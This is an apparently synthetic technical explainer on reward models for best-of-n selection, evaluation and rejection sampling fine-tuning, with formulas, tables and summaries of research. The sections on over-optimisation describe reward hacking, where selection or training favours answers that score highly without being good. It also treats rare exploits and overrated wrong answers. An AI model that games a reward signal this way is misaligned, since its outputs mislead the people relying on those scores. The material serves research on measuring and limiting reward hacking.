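# Reward models for best-of-n data selection and for evaluating language models

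## What a reward model is and what its score can be used for

A reward model is a model trained to score the output of language models. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which predicts how good people would judge the answer to be. Researchers first learned rewards from human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, and around 2019 they applied the method to text. It then became a standard part of training chat assistants. Researchers can also use the score to pick the best of several answers or to evaluate a finished model.

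### How a chat model is made

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it may well follow a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on prompts paired with good answers. Usually only the answer's tokens count towards the training error, so the model learns to write answers rather than prompts. Preference training follows, using judgments about which of two answers to a prompt is better.

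*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of using a reward model to train a language model. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from the pretrained model GPT-3. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and about 33,000 prompts with ranked answers to train a reward model. It then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

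The last step usually uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the policy, which is the language model being trained, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy slightly to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with both probabilities measured relative to the starting model.

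Preference training is now used alongside rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that starts with supervised fine-tuning, moves through reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use, and ends with preference training. The recipe puts preference training last to limit the policy's exposure to a reward that is easier to game than a correctness check. The model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark still rose from 38.6% to 53.0% during that stage. Projects that stick to checkable tasks often skip preference training, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training. Reward models matter most where no program can check the answer, as with advice, explanation and prose.

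### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. Developers collect these comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this as a core reason why such data work. *Lecture 2* of the accompanying course gives a simple example, in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The chosen answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the rejected answer mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff".

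Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per session by asking labelers to rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch prevented the overfitting.

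The labels are noisy. Pairs of InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of held-out labelers with 69.6%. An accuracy near 70% can therefore be close to the highest the data allow. The labels also reflect the preferences of a particular group, about 40 contractors following OpenAI's instructions.

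Many pairs no longer involve a human reader. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how developers made 125,000 pairs for the open model OLMo 3 by taking the chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Nobody compared the two texts, so the label records only which model wrote each answer.

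### From two scores to a probability

To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers the first item is its share of the two strengths together. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Neural networks produce numbers of either sign, so the reward model's score stands for the logarithm of the strength. Write *a* for the score of the chosen answer and *b* for the score of the rejected one:

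P(chosen preferred) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln P = ln(1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose a reward model gives the good answer about the sky 2.0 and the vague one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so P = 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82, and the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, P would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 1 − P, so it is about four and a half times as large for the swapped scores as for the original ones. Once the model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, that pair has almost no further effect on training.

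The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability and the same loss. Each pair also compares two answers to a single prompt, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change the loss. The loss therefore trains the model to order answers within a prompt but does not fix a common zero across prompts.

### How a language model becomes a scorer

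Developers make a reward model from an ordinary language model by replacing its final layer. At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and the original final layer converts this into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The replacement layer is much smaller. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce a single score. Developers read the score at the last token of the answer, normally a special end-of-text marker, because the hidden state there can depend on the whole prompt and answer.

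Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt an early OpenAI system for summarising Reddit posts and recorded these steps in detail in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). They started the reward model from the supervised fine-tuned model and gave the new layer random weights. After training, they shifted all scores by a constant so that the average score of human-written reference summaries was zero. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 63% for a reward model with one billion parameters to 69% for one with 6.9 billion.

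### What the number is and is not

*Why reward models are key for alignment*, a 2024 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes a small test. Lambert used an off-the-shelf reward model to score a sentence repeatedly, adding one word or punctuation mark each time. The score under each word below is for the sentence up to and including that word.

| I | love | to | walk | the | dog | , | what | do | you | like | ? |
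|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.344 | 1.152 | 2.174 | −0.385 | 0.176 | 2.305 | 1.619 | −0.201 | 1.255 | 2.377 | 1.179 | 1.298 |

A fragment that breaks off at "what do you" gets the highest score, well above that of the finished sentence. Lambert took this as a warning about the filter developers put their models through. The training procedure explains much of this result. Huang and colleagues point out that the loss depends on the score only at the end marker, so the reward is undefined for a text without one. When they computed their own reward model's score at every token of a complete summary, it was −4.87 at the first token, −7.04 at a later one, and 0.65 at the end marker. The scores before the end marker were almost always negative, whichever policy had written the summary.

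Lambert's test shows that the score can't be read as a running mark for the text so far. The test covers only one model and one sentence, with no prompt, and doesn't measure how well that model ranks finished answers. Unfinished text is a practical problem because answers that hit a length limit have no end marker. Huang and colleagues gave such answers a fixed score of −1 during PPO, while *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) suggests a large penalty such as −10. Anyone who uses a reward model to select or grade answers also has to deal with cut-off ones.

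Scores from different reward models do not share a scale either. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The average score was −30.4 for one model and +16.6 for another. The models also ranked answers differently. When they scored several thousand things, people and concepts as answers to a similar question, five models ranked "Unconditional love" first and one ranked "Sports bra" first.

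A score of 3 is meaningful only when compared with another score from the same model. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gives a human-written summary −1.66 and a summary by the supervised model −3.42. Although both scores are negative, the gap of 1.76 corresponds to a predicted 85% chance that a reader prefers the human-written summary. In their tests, the reward model was more accurate when the gap was wider, but its predicted probabilities did not match the observed ones well.

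### Reward models, judges, critics and verifiers

A reward model is one of several tools for assessing an answer. The main alternatives differ in their inputs, their outputs and how they are made.

| Scorer | Input | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A prompt and one complete answer | One number | Preference pairs |
| Judge | A prompt, one or more answers, and written instructions for judging | Text that ends in a verdict or a score | Often none beyond that of a general language model |
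| Critic model | A prompt and an answer | A written account of the answer's faults, with or without a score | Prompting alone, or further training to write critiques |
| Rule-based verifier | An answer, plus a reference answer, a set of tests or a format rule | Usually pass or fail | None: a programmer writes the rule |

A language model used as a judge depends heavily on its instructions. The widely copied judge prompt in Lambert's textbook, for example, instructs the model to be impartial, ignore the order and length of the two answers, and explain its comparison before naming a winner or declaring a tie. A reward model needs no such instructions, but it doesn't explain its scores. A verifier applies a rule and has no learned parameters, so, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses, it is only as good as that rule and works only where there is an unambiguous right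 answer.

The literature uses "reward model" more broadly than the table does. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, counts judges as "generative" reward models and describes hybrids that write a critique and then output a number. Some reward models learn from correctness labels instead of preference pairs. Outcome reward models predict whether a solution will end in the right answer, and process reward models score each step of the reasoning. Here, "reward model" without a qualifier means the scorer that learns from preference pairs and returns one number.

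### Three uses of a score

The score was originally used as the training signal in reinforcement learning, which shifts the policy towards answers that score higher. Errors in the reward model matter a lot in this use, because thousands of updates push the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates.

Developers can also use the score to sample several answers to a prompt and keep the highest-scoring one, a procedure called best-of-n selection. They can then show that answer to a user or add it to a dataset for further supervised training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists data filtering and selecting answers at inference time among the established uses, alongside reinforcement learning. Best-of-n selection only requires the reward model to rank answers to the same prompt correctly, which the Bradley-Terry loss trains it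 to do.

The third use is evaluation, where a reward model scores a language model's answers to many prompts and the average serves as the language model's grade. The size of the gaps between scores matters here as well as their order, because a few prompts with very large gaps can decide which of two models gets the higher average. Lambert has argued for using reward models more in evaluation, but the practice goes back to InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues chose the final version of their supervised model by its reward model score. They also used the reward model to choose among introductory prompts that two of the researchers had each spent an hour writing to get the best out of plain GPT-3. For the main results, though, they relied on human labelers.

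Selection and evaluation are the subject of what follows, and reinforcement learning comes in only where its results bear on them.

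## How best-of-n selection works and when it stops helping

Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n answers that the policy generates independently for the same prompt. The policy's weights stay the same, so the method works with any model that can produce several answers to a prompt. Each answer kept requires n generations and n scorings.

Best-of-n selection is equivalent to sampling once from a different distribution over answers. That distribution has a simple formula, and much of what selection can and can't do follows from it.

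### The distribution of selected answers

Take a single prompt, and let F(s) be the probability that an answer from the policy scores s or less. The best of n answers scores at most s only if all n of them do. The draws are independent, so the probability of that is F(s)ⁿ. If scores are continuous, so that ties never occur, differentiating F(s)ⁿ gives the density of the winning score: n·F(s)ⁿ⁻¹ times the density of a single score. Selection looks only at the score, so the probability of each answer changes by the same factor:

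new probability = original probability × n·F(s)ⁿ⁻¹

With n = 4, a top-scoring answer becomes four times as likely, an answer at the 90th percentile about 2.9 times as likely, and a median answer half as likely. With n = 16, a top-scoring answer becomes 16 times as likely, and a median answer falls to 1/2,048 of its original probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for a finite set of answers with distinct scores. The new probability of the answer with score s is F(s)ⁿ, where F(s) is the original probability of scoring at most s, minus the nth power of the original probability of scoring strictly less than s.

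The factor never exceeds n, and best-of-n can only return answers that the policy could already write. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of finding a rare exploit, an answer that scores well without being good, depends on how often the policy writes one and on the number of draws. The same is true of rare excellent answers. If the policy writes a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts, that kind appears in 1.6% of batches of 16 and in 63% of batches of 1,000.

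### Win rate and distance from the policy

The win rate is the chance that the selected answer scores higher than one fresh answer from the same policy, with a tie counted as half a win. Suppose we draw n + 1 answers and set one aside as the fresh one. Without ties, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the fresh answer has it with probability 1/(n + 1), and the selected answer wins with probability n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. Beirami and colleagues proved that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound, because ties lower the win rate. If a policy has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the win rate can't exceed 75% however large n becomes.

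These wins are measured with the same reward model that selected the answers. A reward model that assigned random scores would also produce a 94% win rate at n = 16, without improving the answers.

The usual measure of how far selection moves the policy is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Here it is the average, over selected answers, of the logarithm of the factor above. Write u for the percentile F(s) of the selected answer. The logarithm of the factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. Since u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the average of log u is −1/n, which gives:

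KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the formula gives a divergence of 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.17 nats for n = 64, so the divergence grows more slowly than the number of samples. Developers usually want it small, because a policy that stays close to the original model has probably kept its other abilities.

This formula is an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues showed, though many earlier papers treated it as exact. The derivation assumes that scores are continuous, but real policies often produce the same answer more than once. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the policy's most likely answer, so the formula is accurate for long, varied prose and moderate n. For a prompt like "What is the capital of France?",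 they found that the bound was already loose at n of about 20, meaning that selection changes the policy less than the formula suggests.

### How much quality a noisy scorer buys

If the scores of the policy's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected score of the best answer is 1.03 standard deviations above average for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. Going from 4 samples to 16 adds 0.74 standard deviations. Going from 16 to 64 adds less than 0.6 but requires four times as many additional samples.

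What matters is the true quality of the selected answer. Measure quality in standard deviations too, and suppose that score and quality are jointly normal, with correlation ρ among answers to the same prompt. An answer that scores s standard deviations above average then has an expected quality of ρs. Because selection depends only on the score, the expected quality of the selected answer is ρ times the expected top score:

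expected true gain = ρ × expected maximum of n standard normal draws

A perfect scorer (ρ = 1) achieves the maximum gain, and random selection achieves none. In this model, ρ therefore equals the scorer's recovery, which is the share of a perfect scorer's gain that the scorer achieves. The table shows the figures for a scorer with ρ = 0.5.

| n | Win rate under the scorer | KL formula (nats) | Expected top score | Expected true gain, ρ = 0.5 |
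|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

With this scorer, 64 samples give about the same true gain as five samples with a perfect scorer. At n = 16, the selected answer scores higher than a fresh answer 94% of the time but is truly better only about 74% of the time. Improving the scorer can therefore help far more than drawing more samples.

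The score also overstates the gain. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and the noise has three times the variance of quality. The correlation is again 0.5, but if quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, the score has a standard deviation of 2. The best of 16 answers then scores 3.5 points above average, but its quality is only 0.88 points above average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. The gap between the selected answer's score and its quality grows with n.

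### Why more samples can make answers worse

In the model above, the gap widens but quality never falls, because the expected maximum always increases with n and multiplying it by a fixed positive ρ doesn't change that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes the same point about normal quality with independent normal noise. In that case, expected quality rises by a constant fraction of a point for each extra point of score, equal to the variance of quality divided by the total variance. Quality did fall in the paper's experiments, however. This kind of over-optimisation requires the relationship between score and quality to change at the top of the score range.

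Best-of-n selection can stop helping when the scorer's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a score equal to true quality plus an independent error, and considers only answers that score above a rising threshold, which closely resembles best-of-n with a growing n. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality above the threshold grows without bound. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, average quality eventually falls back to the average for the policy's unselected answers, because an extreme score then nearly always comes from an extreme error and carries almost no information about quality.

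Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, and a direct search for token sequences with extreme scores found only modest scores. This is partly reassuring, but their favourable result requires errors to be independent of quality, and they expect real reward models to violate this condition.

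A reward model's errors can also concentrate on rare answers, because it learns from ordinary ones. Sampling with a large n is more likely to produce these rare answers. For example, Gao and colleagues point out that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

A small calculation shows how this produces a peak. It uses the same scorer, with ρ = 0.5, but assumes that one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the scorer give it a higher score than any ordinary answer. The true quality of these flawed answers is two standard deviations below average. With 16 samples, a flawed answer rarely appears, and the expected gain is 0.84, close to the 0.88 in the table. With 64 samples, the expected gain is 0.98, near its peak. With 1,000 samples, a flawed answer is selected 63% of the time and the expected gain is −0.67,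 so choosing an answer at random would be better. A test set of 300 answers would probably contain no flawed answers, so the scorer would look as good as before.

In this example, quality rises to a single peak and then falls. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, as n increases, the expected quality under best-of-n either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. As worded, the theorem covers any bounded measure of quality, which is too general, because the curve can have two peaks if good answers cluster in the middle of the score range and again near the top. The conclusion holds when quality rises with the score and then drops. A developer can then look for the best n by trying increasing values until quality falls.

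### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in 2022. Measuring quality across many values of n requires many human judgments, so they used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used up to 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with each proxy and measured the quality of those answers with the gold model.

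As n grew, the gold score rose at first and then declined. The researchers fitted it with a curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here, α describes how fast quality improves at the start, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting level at d = α/β. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions in an experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that it still fit well.

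Larger proxies had a smaller β, so selection kept helping up to a larger n. The effect on n is large because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If a better reward model moves the peak from d = 1.5 to d = 3, the best n rises from about 25 to about 22,000. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. Its quality peaked at nearly the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

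The gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3 models with the same kind of scoring layer, so they may share mistakes that people would notice. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The coefficients were fitted to those models and shouldn't be used to choose n today.

Later experiments used problems with known answers, so they needed no stand-in for human judgment. Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) sampled up to 512 answers per problem from a three-billion-parameter Llama model and selected among them with a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

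In one example, the reward model overrated a detailed but wrong answer. The problem asks for the difference between the amounts of laundry that two people do, one of whom does half as much as a third person. The answer explains each step at length but halves the wrong person's amount and gets 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model ranked it at or near the top of 1,000 answers. It ranked a short, correct answer to another problem 976th.

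### Coverage and the limits of selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out what any selection rule can guarantee. Their analysis compares the selected answers with those of a better target policy, and the result depends on two quantities defined for each prompt. The first is the reward model's error, ε, which is the square root of its average squared error on the policy's ordinary answers. The second is the coverage coefficient, C, which measures how well the policy already covers the target's answers. It is the probability that the target writes an answer divided by the probability that the policy does, averaged over the target's answers.

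Suppose 10% of the policy's answers are correct, and the target writes only those correct answers, in the same proportions. Each is ten times as likely under the target, so C = 10. A low C therefore means good coverage. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues proved that the expected quality of best-of-n falls short of the target by at most about:

C/n + ε√n

The C/n term, which shrinks as n grows, reflects the risk that the sample contains no answer as good as the target's. The ε√n term reflects the risk of choosing an overrated answer. Selection can make any answer up to n times as likely, so the average squared error can be up to n times as large among selected answers as among ordinary ones, and its square root up to √n times as large.

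The best n balances the two terms and guarantees a shortfall at most proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues also proved that best-of-n can do no better than this in some cases. The lower limit for any selection rule is proportional to ε√C. Ignoring constants, including C, an ε of 0.001 leads to a shortfall of 0.01 with best-of-n and 0.001 with the best possible rule.

These are worst-case results. Best-of-n does better under stricter coverage, where the ratio stays below a fixed limit for every answer and not just on average. With a well-chosen n, it then comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rule. Tasks with clearly right and wrong answers meet this stricter condition. In the example above, the ratio is ten for every correct answer.

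Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism to reach the lower limit more generally. It gives each answer zero weight if its score is below a cutoff, and otherwise a weight proportional to how far the score exceeds the cutoff. It sets the cutoff so that the weights average one. The algorithm then goes through the samples, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. A separate parameter, β, controls how fast the weights grow and limits how much more likely any answer can become, however many samples the developer draws. The guarantee therefore doesn't get worse as n increases.

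The experiments compared this rule with plain best-of-n using 8,192 samples per problem. The table shows the relative change in GSM8K accuracy, compared with a single answer from the same small policy, Phi-3-Mini. The margins of error are about one percentage point.

| Reward model | Parameters | Plain best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
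| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The choice of reward model matters far more here than the choice of rule. With the two larger reward models, plain selection from thousands of answers still gave a large improvement. The comparison also gives the new rule an advantage, because the researchers picked its best β but kept n fixed for best-of-n. Even so, many of the differences across their tasks were not statistically significant.

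Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute how much the theoretical weakness matters. Because reward models learn from comparisons, the size of their scores has no natural unit, so Sriraman and Block measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two ordinary answers in the wrong order. They measure success by the win rate under true quality. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and InferenceTimePessimism can be much worse. The two analyses are compatible because a few disastrous answers can ruin average quality while hardly affecting the win rate. For training data, the choice between the two analyses depends on how much harm a rare bad example does. In both, too large an n leads to over-optimisation.

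### Softer selection

As a simple remedy for over-optimisation, Sriraman and Block suggest drawing N answers, ranking them by score, and picking one at random from the top N/M. With N = 1,000 and M = 16, this means picking from the top 63. No answer becomes much more than M times as likely as it was before selection, so drawing more samples no longer increases the risk of over-optimisation. Developers still have to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the standard method where a carefully chosen n is enough.

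Another option, soft best-of-n, selects each sampled answer with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). A λ of zero makes the choice random, and a very large λ makes it the same as best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing λ, or n itself. It takes a set of answers with both reward model scores and trusted quality scores, and finds the setting at which stronger selection stops improving quality. In a simulation where the reward model was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, soft selection with the right λ yielded about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50. The main drawback is that HedgeTune needs trusted scores, though developers only have to collect them once for a given policy and reward model.

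Soft selection has worked less well in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that turn images and instructions into movements. With 75 candidate actions, the overall benefit was modest, and no single setting worked best on both performance measures for every type of scorer error.

Yu and colleagues correct the reward model's scores before selecting an answer. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers from the policy. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so subtracting a multiple of its prediction error from the score penalizes those answers. Training the network requires prompts and sampled answers but no human labels. On GSM8K, accuracy with the corrected score peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512, compared with 71.5% for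 the reward model alone.

The correction helped less on other tasks. The researchers had trained the network only on GSM8K, and accuracy with the corrected score still fell from 18.5% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Ignoring the reward model and selecting the most ordinary-looking answer reached 22.1% at n = 512, so the reward model was lowering accuracy on those tasks. Some of the correction's benefit may come from formatting, since the penalty favours answers that end in the format requested in the prompt.

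### Stopping early

A developer can also sample until an answer's score reaches a threshold, instead of fixing n. If one answer in 16 meets the threshold, this takes 16 draws on average. Beirami and colleagues derived the resulting win rate, which in this case is 96.9% as judged by the scorer, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16. The divergence is also higher, at 2.77 nats instead of 1.84. Threshold sampling therefore has the higher win rate for the same average number of draws, but best-of-n has the higher win rate for the same divergence.

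If sampling stops at the first answer that scores above a threshold, the returned answers follow the policy's own distribution, restricted to scores above that threshold. Sriraman and Block's rule approximates this same distribution, so stopping early also protects against over-optimisation. Sampling ends once an answer is good enough, rather than continuing in search of a higher score.

The threshold is hard to choose because a score that marks a good answer to one prompt may mark a poor answer to another. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) addresses this by collecting data in which labelers can either choose the best answer or reject them all. The reward model learns to score each answer relative to the option of rejecting them all, so a positive score means that the answer is acceptable for its prompt. The method samples answers in small batches and stops as soon as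 a batch contains an acceptable one.

Rho and Lee tested this on generating text with a given sentiment, using film reviews. With ordinary best-of-n, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as n rose from 1 to 32. Their method reduced such failures by 70% when tuned for reliability and was 22% faster on average when tuned for speed. The task is narrow, but the ability to reject every answer is useful for building a dataset, because the best of n answers to a hard prompt may still be too poor to train on.

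## How selected answers are used to train a better model

Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains a model on its own best-of-n answers, so that it writes better answers without drawing n samples each time. The name comes from statistics, where rejection sampling means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding some of the draws to imitate one that is harder to sample. The method does not use reinforcement learning, and Lambert presents it as the simplest way to train with a reward model.

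### The training loop

One round has five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts, either from the supervised fine-tuning data or newly collected.
2. Sample n answers to each prompt from the current model.
3. Score every answer with the reward model.
4. Keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.
5. Fine-tune the model on those answers, with the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning.

The developer can then repeat the round with the improved model. Lambert says developers typically sample 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next token, so all n answers are identical and selecting among them has no effect.

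*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes a complete training run. Each round involved generating and scoring 32 answers for each of 2,048 prompts, a total of 65,536 answers, to get 2,048 training examples. The rounds continued until the reward levelled off. Sampling from the latest model was far more sample-efficient than always sampling from the starting one.

Developers also have to decide which weights to train. The run above kept training the latest model. STaR and ReST-EM, two methods for teaching reasoning, also sample from the latest model but restart training from the starting model in each round, as *B-STaR* (2024) explains. The alignment-tax researchers combined the two approaches by gathering best-of-32 answers from the whole run after the last round and fine-tuning the starting model on them, with added techniques to keep it from forgetting earlier abilities.

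### One answer per prompt or the highest scores overall

Suppose a developer samples four answers to each of four prompts and wants to keep four of the 16. The scores below are invented, and the best score for each prompt is in bold.

| Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Australia | **3.1** | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Write a reminder about an unpaid invoice | 2.2 | 1.4 | **2.7** | 0.9 |
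| Explain why the Moon has phases | 1.1 | **1.9** | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Find the error in a long proof | −2.0 | **−0.6** | −1.7 | −2.4 |

Keeping the best answer to each prompt gives one example of each task. If the four highest-scoring answers across all prompts are kept instead, with scores of 3.1, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.7, the training data contains three statements that the capital is Canberra and one invoice reminder, but nothing about the Moon and no proof. Lambert warns that selecting across all prompts can favour easy prompts in this way.

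The overall rule also drops the proof prompt, where selecting the best answer makes a large difference. That answer scores 1.1 points above the average for its prompt, compared with only 0.2 points for the best answer about Canberra.

There is also little basis for comparing scores across prompts. A reward model trained on preference pairs has no common zero across prompts, so it could just as well score every answer about the proof ten points higher. The overall rule would then keep all four of those answers, including the worst. Keeping the best answer to each prompt would select the same answers with or without this shift.

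### Discarding poor answers and poor prompts

The best of the sampled answers to a hard prompt may still be wrong, and training on it could make the model worse. One remedy is to discard answers that a reward model scores below a fixed threshold. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes filtering synthetic dialogues this way.

Applying a fixed threshold means comparing scores across prompts. NVIDIA's reward model was better suited to this than most because it learned to predict human ratings of five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness, and its score was a weighted sum of those predictions. Even so, a fixed threshold would favour easy prompts. When NVIDIA had one model answer both synthetic prompts and prompts from real users, the answers to the synthetic prompts scored higher for helpfulness on average. NVIDIA explained that it is easier to be helpful when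 the prompt is simple.

A developer can avoid this problem by setting a separate threshold for each prompt. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) does this for a system that predicts which item a user will want next. A teacher model writes several chains of reasoning for each example, and a frozen model scores them by how much they help it predict the correct item. The best chain enters the training data only if the frozen model predicts the item better with it than from the user's history alone.

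Reward models can also filter prompts. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write new prompts and scored each prompt by the lowest reward among K sampled answers. They probably used the lowest reward because an unclear or unanswerable prompt tends to produce at least one bad answer. A single cut-off for all prompts changed the mix of topics, because some topics score higher than others. They therefore generated 32 new prompts from each of 5,000 pairs of examples and kept the highest-scoring prompt from each set of 32.

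Scoring prompts by their worst answer probably removes hard prompts along with the unclear ones. In the invented table, the proof would be removed first. But hard prompts can be the most useful. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built datasets for teaching reasoning. The best filter for code kept the questions that a language model rated most difficult, while the best for mathematics and science kept those that drew the longest answers. Compared with random selection, the best filter improved results by 4% for mathematics and 6% for code.

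### Preference pairs from sampled answers

Rejection sampling fine-tuning keeps only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. A developer who plans to use DPO can instead keep two answers, a high-scoring one as the chosen answer and a low-scoring one as the rejected answer. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues built 5,000 such pairs by scoring 64 answers per prompt with an eight-billion-parameter reward model. When scores were close, they favored the shorter answer as the chosen one. Otherwise, training could have made the model's answers longer and longer.

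DPO uses only the order of the two answers. NVIDIA found that it taught the model to avoid rejected answers even when they were nearly as good as the chosen ones. Its alternative, reward-aware preference optimisation, trains the model to reproduce the size of the gap between the two rewards. The model is therefore trained towards a much smaller gap for a pair with scores of 4.0 and 3.9 than for one with scores of 4.0 and 1.0. This method depends on the reward model getting the size of the gap right, which is a stricter requirement than ranking the answers correctly.

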